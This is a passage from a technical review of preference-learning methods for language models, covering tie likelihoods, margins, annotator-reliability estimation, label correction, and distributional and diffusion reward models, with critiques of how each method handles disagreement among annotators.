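| Model | Accuracy where annotators agree | AUROC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones |
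|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.725 | 0.726 |
| DPO on majority labels | 0.795 | 0.751 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.740 | 0.550 |
| SimPO, a loss without a reference model, on majority labels | 0.895 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 0.900 | 0.812 |

The AUROC is the more relevant result, since it measures whether the model is less certain on pairs people disagree on. FGD-Align's AUROC is 0.06 higher than DPO's, and 0.05 higher on HelpSteer2. But FGD-Align was trained on graded judgements on several criteria, while the baselines were trained only on majority labels. A test on MultiPref pairs relabelled by language models helps separate the effect of these richer labels from that of the loss. Using FGD-Align's aggregation with the ordinary DPO loss raised accuracy from 0.785 to 0.855, and the soft-label loss raised it further to 0.900.

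The fuzzy numbers probably contribute nothing. Each is a symmetric triple of the same width, so the published formulas give the same final label as the central values alone. Pan and colleagues nonetheless report an accuracy of 0.900 with triples and 0.855 with single values. The difference, nine pairs out of 200, must come from something else, perhaps variation between runs.

They also measure how close the model's predictions are to 50% on divided pairs, treating exactly 50% as ideal. But 50% isn't ideal for a three-to-one vote, and a model that ignored its input and always predicted 50% would get a perfect score. The untrained model scored 0.920 on this measure and FGD-Align scored 0.921.

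### A tie as a third outcome

Soft labels can absorb ties by counting each as half a vote for either side. Statisticians have long had likelihoods that predict ties explicitly. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published one in 1967, which Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as Bradley-Terry with a tie threshold. The annotator perceives the reward gap with some random noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than $t$:

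$$P(A) = \sigma(u-t), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-u-t), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B).$$

R. R. Davidson's model of 1970 instead leaves the odds of A against B at $e^u$, as in Bradley-Terry, and gives ties a share of their own:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u/2}}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}+\nu}.$$

To use either model with DPO, a developer substitutes the implied reward gap for $u$ and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. The two models differ mainly on pairs where one response is much better than the other. If both predict 20% ties when the responses are equally good, then at a gap of 2.20 Rao-Kupper predicts 7% ties and Davidson predicts 13%.

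Both models assume that ties come from a small reward gap, which limits how well they can represent disagreement. With the tie parameter held fixed, a tie affects the gap exactly as half a vote for each response would in Davidson's model, and as one full vote for each would in Rao and Kupper's. A pair that everyone calls a tie and a pair that splits people into two equal camps therefore both end up with a gap of zero. The policy treats the two pairs alike, even though the collected labels distinguish them. Preserving the difference would require a tie parameter that varies from pair to pair.

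The same idea extends to graded answers. Khorasani and colleagues write out an ordinal likelihood, in which cutpoints divide the perceived gap into categories such as "slightly better" and "much better". However, they train with margins instead.

### Margins for strong preferences

A margin $m$ changes the loss on a pair to $-\log\sigma(u-m)$. Padmakumar and colleagues set it by estimated disagreement when they trained reward models in 2024. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each pair ten times and used

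$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5},$$

where $k$ is the number of verdicts for the first response. A unanimous pair gets a margin of 1 and an evenly split one a margin of 0.

When a pair has only one human label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, whatever the margin. At $m = 0$ it is the ordinary loss, so a pair that splits people evenly still pushes the scores apart, whereas a soft label of 1/2 would pull them together. The margin only strengthens the push on unanimous pairs, by 46% when the gap is zero. It also doesn't depend on which response the synthetic votes favored. If all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, and the loss pushes the model harder toward the human label.

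Even so, the reward model's predictions moved closer to human estimates of how many people would prefer each response. For prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and for prompts with one correct answer it stayed at about 0.80. Most of the improvement came from data unlike the training set, particularly PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. It fell slightly on two of the four datasets used in training. Each dataset contributed only 25 of the 150 test pairs, so the changes on individual datasets are uncertain. The ten votes also all come from one model, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't settle how to represent minority viewpoints fairly.

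### Margins with a scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues take the margin from human judgements of strength, and add a learned scale $q$ for each prompt. With strength $k$ from 1 to 3 and a constant $\tau$, they test two scores to put inside the logistic function:

$$\frac{u - \tau k}{q} \quad\text{(whole-residual)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u}{q} - \tau k \quad\text{(advantage-only)}.$$

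A large $q$ means that judgements on a prompt are noisy. In the whole-residual version, the gap has to exceed $\tau k$ on every prompt, and $q$ affects only how sharply the loss changes around that point. In the advantage-only version, a noisy prompt needs a larger gap. Both versions treat disagreement as noise around a shared reward, with the amount of noise varying by prompt.

Votes alone can't determine this scale, because doubling both the rewards and $q$ changes no predicted choice. Known margins can determine it, but only if they don't add up the way differences between scores do. Suppose that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 3. No three scores have those differences, so the mismatch determines the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are unrestricted, such a mismatch is both necessary and sufficient to determine the scale. Excluding a few responses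 paired with themselves, they found a mismatch for 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2.

In practice, they therefore learn $q$ as a function of the prompt's features. They train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, measure the gaps on the remaining fifth, and fit a small network to predict how far those gaps are from the margins. They acknowledge that the result may reflect an unclear task or errors by the auxiliary policies as much as uncertainty among annotators.

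The best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, compared with 56.6% with $q$ fixed at 1, so learning the scale seems to help. Without length normalisation, the whole-residual version won 55.8% and the advantage-only version 53.3%. Skywork's reward model judged all these comparisons. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the best version had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 17.8% with the scale fixed.

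HelpSteer3 is also a poor dataset for studying disagreement. In an audit of 2,559 of its response pairs, Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases where all the others agreed. When the others' preferences were weak, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time, and when they were stronger, the held-out annotator always agreed. This supports using preference strength as a signal. But the counts imply that annotators split over the better response on at most about 8% of the pairs, so a method could do well on HelpSteer3 without handling divided votes.

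### A distribution of preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let sensitivity vary at random between comparisons. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser relative to the reference model, so that $u = \beta\Delta$ in ordinary DPO. MixDPO replaces the fixed $\beta$ with a distribution and averages over it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

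Training fits a log-normal or gamma distribution over $\beta$ together with the policy. A judgement with a large $\beta$ nearly always favours the better response, and one with $\beta$ near zero is close to random.

Both distributions allow only positive values, so nobody in this model prefers the response with the lower reward. MixDPO can explain a three-to-one vote for A by supposing that half the annotators are sure of A and the rest answer at random, but it can't represent a quarter of annotators reliably preferring B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

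They also suggest that the learned variance of $\beta$ measures how heterogeneous a dataset is. The variance stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets built to capture diverse values, than on Anthropic's HH. But the votes only weakly support this reading, because when a prompt has only one pair, any distribution of $\beta$ can match any vote share if $\Delta$ takes the right value. The learned variance may therefore depend as much on what the network fits easily as on the annotators.

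The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
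| HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version does at least as well as DPO everywhere, while the gamma version does much worse on HH. On Community Alignment, all three methods left Pythia worse than before preference training. In Khorasani and colleagues' runs on HelpSteer3, the log-normal version won 48% to 50% of comparisons with DPO.

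Imai and colleagues also tested MixDPO without a judge, using held-out human choices from PRISM. MixDPO increased the average difference in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. This difference also grows when a model simply becomes more extreme, so the result doesn't establish that MixDPO predicts more of any group's choices correctly.

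### Estimating each annotator's reliability

*RE-PO* uses information that the other losses ignore: who cast each vote. It assumes that every pair has one true preference and that annotator $k$ reports it with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of $p = \sigma(u)$, the probability of seeing that label is

$$p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k).$$

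Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that the label is correct,

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)},$$

and the second uses $w$ as a soft label in the DPO loss and sets $\eta_k$ to the average $w$ of that annotator's votes. In practice, training updates $\eta_k$ gradually after each batch, from a starting value of 0.9.

RE-PO catches some real labelling mistakes. One prompt asked for a topic as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number, but the labelled winner then rambled through a long series of invented problems, while the loser included only a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037.

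The trouble is that an annotator who reliably wants something else also looks unreliable. Suppose that three annotators always choose A-like responses and a fourth always chooses B-like ones. The model starts by giving the majority's choice a probability of 0.75, matching the votes, and every annotator starts at 0.9. If the model fits its labels exactly in each round, the formulas give:

| Round | Probability of the majority's choice | Reliability of the three | Reliability of the fourth |
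|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.003 |

When an annotator's reliability is below 0.5, RE-PO counts their vote for the opposite response. By the end, the fourth annotator's votes for B count as almost full votes for A. Someone who clicked at random would have a reliability of about 0.5, so their votes would have no effect. RE-PO therefore penalizes perfectly consistent dissent more than random clicking.

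This is an extreme case. A person who likes short answers but otherwise shares the majority's taste would keep a reliability above 0.5, and their votes would still count in the right direction, with less weight. But the votes alone can't show which camp is right, because reversing every preference the model predicts and replacing each $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. The majority comes out as right only because of the initial model and the general presumption that annotators are reliable.

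*RE-PO* proves that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes a model that already matches the true preferences. The paper discusses a badly calibrated starting model as a limitation, but not legitimate minority views. Its controlled test doesn't address minority views either, because it reverses some of the training labels at random, which is the kind of disagreement the method assumes. In that test, which took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimated reliability closely followed the actual error rate.

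On MultiPref, the method gave most of the 227 annotators in the training data a reliability near 1, with a tail of much lower values. *RE-PO* describes the annotators in that tail as noisy, and also as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". The second description would fit a minority with stable tastes just as well. Asking annotators the same question more than once could separate careless ones from consistent dissenters. So could training a small model on only the low-reliability annotators' votes and testing whether it predicts their choices on new pairs.

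Other recent work shares the assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability in a similar way, even for controversial topics, and states that "a latent true preference exists". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses each annotator's inconsistency ratio to assess whether preferences are valid.

All of RE-PO's reported gains were measured with language models as judges. Training on MultiPref with RE-PO instead of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral, came on data without annotator names, where RE-PO treats all labels as coming from one annotator. That gain also depended on setting the starting reliability to 0.9, since the win rate was about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

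### Reversing labels that the model finds unlikely

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, correct labels without knowing who gave them. They assume that each label is clean, flipped or effectively a tie, and use the policy's own reward gap as evidence. During training they standardise the gap by its running mean and spread. A high value gives more weight to "clean", a low one to "flip", and one near zero to "tie". With $q$ for these weights, which sum to 1, the corrected loss is

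$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(u) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-u) + q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\big(1+e^{|u|}\big).$$

The last term is the DPO loss, but it treats the response that is currently ahead as the loser, which pulls the gap toward zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO and gradually mixes in the correction, more strongly where one of the three weights dominates.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO. The next-best method, a baseline called rDPO, won 55.5%, and RE-PO won 49.2%. Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length-regularised DPO for rDPO, so it may not be the noise-corrected loss. PLC-DPO beat DPO on two of the four training datasets, with average win rates of 60.7% and 74.3%, and was level with it on the other two. The judge was again a Skywork reward model. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge,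 PLC-DPO won 56.8% of 200 comparisons and 61.3% of 80.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether each of the three weights responds to the kind of problem it is meant to handle. After they reversed 20% of the labels, the average flip weight was 0.473 on reversed pairs and 0.197 on the rest. When they replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%.

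They then ran a model trained on other data on MultiPref, to see how it treated real disagreement:

| MultiPref pairs | Number | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right, and with thousands of pairs the differences are statistically clear, but they are tiny. Even when most annotators called a tie, the method gave the tie loss only a tenth of the weight, so it would treat divided and unanimous pairs almost identically. The table leaves out the flip weight, which would show how often the method reverses a minority's vote.

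The minority problem is more serious here than for RE-PO, because one vote against the policy's current preference can be enough to trigger a reversal. Cho and colleagues recognize that the policy may reinforce its own early errors, and they address this with the gradual start and a comparison with an independent reward model. On clean data, the flip weight predicted where that model disagreed with the labels, with an AUROC of 0.779. But a reward model trained on pooled preferences also favors the majority. If it and the policy both favor long answers, both will count a vote for the short one as an error.

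## Reward models that predict a distribution

A reward model that gives each response a single score will score two responses the same whether annotators are indifferent between them or evenly split over which is better. A model could distinguish these cases by predicting a reward distribution for each response, meaning a range of possible scores with their probabilities. Two equally good responses would then get similar, narrow distributions, while a response that some people love and others hate would get a wide one.

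### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary reward models rank by Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning in the same 2023 paper. In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The score that a random annotator would give is treated as a draw from the normal distribution with those parameters, and the annotator prefers whichever response draws the higher score. If the two draws are independent, then

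$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded choice.

The training data contains no scores, but the model can still learn something about the spread of a response's scores, because a wide spread moves the response's share of votes toward 50% against every opponent. Suppose response A has a mean of 0 and faces two opponents with means of 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If A's standard deviation is also 1, it beats the weaker opponent 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, the figures are 74% and 26%. Changing A's mean couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise or lower both figures together.

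In the other version, which is categorical, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so the distribution can have any shape the list allows. The predicted vote for A is the total probability that A scores higher, plus half the probability that the scores are equal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much hidden context a dataset contains by computing $r^2$, which is the variance of the predicted means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, so the measure detected the mixture even though the model was not told which half each pair came from. The categorical model's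 $r^2$ also dropped, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41, but its values were lower throughout, so $r^2$ is comparable between datasets only when the model type is the same.

Mixing two sets of instructions creates an unusually large disagreement, however. Annotators who all received the same instructions are a harder test.

### Detecting the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues ran that test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They kept the normal distribution but trained on graded labels. A difference between the two scores counts as a tie if it is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction, and a significant preference if it is larger. The model therefore predicts a probability for each of five labels, and training minimises the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and this prediction.

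The grades carry information that a vote share loses. The table shows what the model predicts for two pairs whose mean scores are equal.

| Standard deviation of the difference | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Both pairs have a soft label of 1/2, but people are nearly indifferent about one and sharply divided about the other.

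Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two scores are independent, because annotators tend to score similar responses alike. During training, they subtracted $2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$ from the variance of the difference, where $\rho$ is a tuned constant times the share of annotators who called a tie. For HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response separately, they trained another model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5.

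They again used AUROC to measure how well each model identifies pairs on which annotators sharply disagree. For the mean-and-variance models, a pair looks divisive if the means are close together relative to the standard deviations. For the five-way classifier, they instead used the predicted probability of the extreme scores, 1 and 5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
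|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, original 2023 loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels with KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classification with KL loss | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The graded labels help a lot. The model trained with the original loss detected some disagreement but was barely better than chance at predicting which response people prefer, while the model trained with the KL version predicts this as accurately as Bradley-Terry.

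An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, since guessing gives 0.5. Suppose one pair in nine is sharply divided, as in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 10% of pairs that the model rates most divisive. Only about one flagged pair in five would be divided, assuming the model's ratings of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the labels. With four votes per pair, chance partly decides which pairs count as divided, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1.

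*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similarly modest results on three other datasets. The rank correlation between the predicted variance and the variance of the human ratings was only about 0.3 to 0.45, and the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often had a higher correlation than models that predicted the variance directly, which is consistent with the five-way classifier's better performance on HelpSteer2.

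### Why pairs don't fix the scale

Binary choices alone also cannot tell a model the scale of its means and standard deviations. If A's mean is 1 point above B's and both standard deviations are 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people prefer A. It also predicts 76% if the gap is 2 points and both standard deviations are 2. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number does not change any predicted percentage.

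Scaling all responses by the same factor would do little harm, because it doesn't change which responses have the highest means or widest spreads. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted vote. The model might then give one prompt's responses twice the spread of another's even though people are no more divided about them. Sharing one network across prompts makes this less likely, but the votes don't rule it out.

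Graded labels avoid the problem because their cut points, 0.5 and 1.5, are fixed. Doubling the means and standard deviations would therefore turn predicted ties into predicted strong preferences. Fang and colleagues use MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which all record strength of preference, but they reduce the grades to a vote share and count each tie as half a vote for each side. They then fix the scale with a different kind of label.

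### Two anchors

An anchor label records whether a response's score reaches a fixed threshold. With two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, each response is bad, normal or good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that its score reaches each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Since $z_k = (\mu-\tau_k)/\sigma$, there are two equations for two unknowns, and the solution is

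$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response reaches them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so the standard deviation is $2/2 = 1$ and the mean is $-1+1 = 0$. If the probabilities are instead 0.69 and 0.31, then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are about 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

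These labels separate the two explanations of the 76% vote:

| Explanation | A reaches −1 | A reaches 1 | B reaches −1 | B reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1 | 98% | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| Means of 2 and 0, standard deviations of 2 | 93% | 69% | 69% | 31% |

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

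$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the soft-label loss with the normal formula in place of the logistic one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ is the negative log-probability of each response's category, where the three categories have probabilities $1-q_1$, $q_1-q_2$ and $q_2$. Fang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the language models. They prove that the errors in the mean and standard deviation shrink as data grows, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets.

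Models trained with anchors usually rank responses better. On the benchmark RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy using Bradley-Terry with soft labels, 73.2% using the normal model without anchors, and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors, depending on their source. Anchors made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, where the normal model reached 88.2% without them and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, one of the anchored 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

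### Whose disagreement the anchors measure

The proof assumes that each anchor label comes from a fresh draw from the population's scores, as it would if a developer asked many people whether a response is good enough. In the experiments on real data, the anchors come from models rather than people, either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek-V4 judges that score each response on six criteria. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores and record which thresholds each response reaches.

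A response therefore gets one fixed verdict from each source. Suppose half of people love a response, half hate it, and Skywork scores it in the middle. The anchor labels then place it between the thresholds, and the anchor loss favors a narrow spread around the middle, although the true spread is wide. The human votes may widen the predicted spread, but the anchors train it to reflect how predictable Skywork's verdict is.

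The network may be more accurate simply because it learned from a stronger model. Skywork's reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, against 82.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with Skywork's anchors. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for the judge alone. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the predicted spread is right. Fang and colleagues check the predicted standard deviation against the truth only in a simulation, where both votes and anchors come from known distributions. On real data, they show that the predicted means and standard deviations become less correlated, which doesn't establish that the standard deviations match how much people disagree.

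HelpSteer2's human ratings already provide anchors, because "at least 3" and "at least 5" on its scale from 1 to 5 could serve as the two thresholds. Zhang and colleagues train their five-way classifier on these ratings.

### Two camps under one bell curve

A normal distribution misrepresents a population that splits into groups with different opinions, even when its mean and standard deviation are right. Suppose half of annotators give response A a 1 and the other half give it a 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with these values peaks at 3 and puts 38% of annotators between 2 and 4, although none of them gave a score in that range.

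Fitting a normal distribution to split ratings also distorts the predicted votes. If half of people give response A a 1 and half give it a 5, then half prefer A to a response B that everyone gives a 4, but the normal formula predicts 31%. Half also prefer A to a response C that everyone gives a 2, but the formula predicts 69%. A categorical model predicts 50% in both cases, because it can put half the probability on 1 and half on 5.

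Quantile regression is another way to allow several peaks. A quantile is the score below which a given fraction of ratings fall. To learn the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so training moves the prediction toward the score that 90% of ratings fall below. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a series of these predictors on top of a frozen language model for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The predictors need absolute scores. Preference pairs are used only afterwards, to train a small network that decides how much weight to give each attribute.

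Dorka's method averages the attributes' quantiles, which is not the same as mixing their distributions, although Dorka presents the result as a mixture that can show conflicting preferences as separate peaks. If a response always gets 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, every quantile of the combined score is 3, which hides the conflict between the attributes. Only disagreement within an attribute can produce two peaks. On RewardBench, which doesn't test the shape of the distribution, the quantile model scored 91.2, slightly above the 90.8 scored by ArmoRM, a model that predicts one score per attribute.

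All these models also describe each response separately, so they can't capture how the scores of two responses are related, whatever shape of distribution they use. Suppose half of people give A a 5 and half a 1, and the same is true of B. If the same people like both, everyone calls a tie. If the people who like A are the ones who dislike B, half prefer A and half prefer B. The score distributions are identical in the two cases, so a model that draws the scores independently predicts 50% ties in both. Zhang and colleagues' $\rho$ allows for some of this dependence, but they use it only during training, when the annotators' ties are known.

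### Diffusion Reward Models

The newest approach, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), adapts a technique from image generators. It adds random noise to a known score and trains a small network (about 12 million parameters) to predict that noise from the noisy score and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can have any shape. Scoring a response takes 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model.

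The main version was trained on 569,000 examples scored on up to 19 attributes. Wang and colleagues compared its predicted distributions with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. The table gives two distances between these distributions, and lower is better for both. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the five ratings.

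| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, L1 | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 1.006 |
| Same overall rating distribution for every response | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| Same normal distribution for every response | 1.032 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 1.052 |
| One score for each response | 1.032 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 1.386 |

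The diffusion model learned something about individual responses, particularly for helpfulness, but an L1 distance of 0.907 means that about 45% of the probability is on the wrong rating. For correctness, predicting the overall distribution of ratings for every response gave a slightly lower L1 distance and a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.224 against 0.251). With so few ratings per response, no model could get close to zero. The comparison also omits obvious alternatives, such as a five-way classifier or a quantile model, so it doesn't show that diffusion captures disagreement better than they do.

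Wang and colleagues also counted how often the model's scores fell into separate clusters. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings two or more points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Clustering was more common when annotators disagreed more, as it should be. But 43.5% of all responses had ratings two or more points apart, and by these figures the share was only about 53% among responses with clustered predictions.

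The guidance setting, which exaggerates the effect of the text on the score, is another reason for caution. At a value of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Wang and colleagues use 7 because accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 65.6% at that value and 57.6% at 1. Their default therefore favors good rankings over faithful distributions. Using more denoising steps should also make the samples match the learned distribution more closely, but raising the number from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy to 49.4%.

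Preference pairs have no scores, so the method assigns a target of 0.5 to the winner and −0.5 to the loser, whether the vote was unanimous or narrow. A Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised scores reinforces this order. A mediocre response that beats weak opponents and loses to strong ones would have a target of 0.5 in some pairs and −0.5 in others, so the model could learn a distribution with two peaks for such responses even if everyone agrees that they are mediocre. Wang and colleagues compared human ratings only with the version trained on attribute scores, so there is no evidence yet that the spread of the pairwise version reflects disagreement.

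### Rejecting, caution and flagging

A developer can use a predicted distribution to set aside comparisons that the reward model is unsure about. Wang and colleagues drop the 30% of pairs whose predicted vote is closest to 50%. On helpfulness pairs from the benchmark RMB, this raised accuracy from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on those that remained. A developer could also drop the pairs to which an ordinary reward model gives the closest scores, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much that would have helped.

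Cautious scoring ranks responses by a low quantile, or by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to give a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks pit helpfulness against harmlessness, so a harmful answer should have a wide reward distribution. The table shows how often reward models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

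| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution more than halved the categorical model's rate without lowering its accuracy, which was already 2 points below the ordinary model's. Gains elsewhere are much smaller. Wang and colleagues improved results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points when they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean to choose the best of several responses.

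Caution suits harmful answers because it lets a low score from one criterion or group come close to vetoing an answer. The same near-veto does damage when people differ only in taste. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.89, while medium summaries have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations lowers short and long to 0.58, so medium ranks first. Even if the reward model recovered every reader's reward perfectly, this penalty would still favor the length with the lowest average, as DPO did.

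Flagging prompts for a person to read is less risky, because a false alarm wastes only some reading time. Zhang and colleagues used their five-way classifier this way in the WildBench search described earlier. Averaging its predictions over several models' responses should cancel some of the error in each prediction. But they read only the top-ranked prompts, so the search doesn't show how many divisive prompts the classifier missed.

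## Learning groups of annotators and combining their preferences

A reward distribution describes how much people disagree about a response, but not which people would like it. If annotators fall into a few types, a developer can try to learn each type's preferences separately. The developer then has to decide how to use these sets of preferences, which is hardest when everyone will use the same model.

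### How EM-DPO finds the types

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, an algorithm that trains $K$ policies, one for each type of annotator, and estimates the share $\eta_k$ of annotators who belong to type $k$. It is named after expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data from hidden groups, which alternates between estimating each person's group and refitting each group's model.

The algorithm needs a formula for how each type chooses. If $C$ is the set of responses on offer and $\hat r_k$ is the implied reward of the $k$-th policy, the probability that an annotator of type $k$ picks $y_w$ is

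$$P_k(y_w \mid C) = \frac{e^{\hat r_k(x,\,y_w)}}{\sum_{y \in C} e^{\hat r_k(x,\,y)}}.$$

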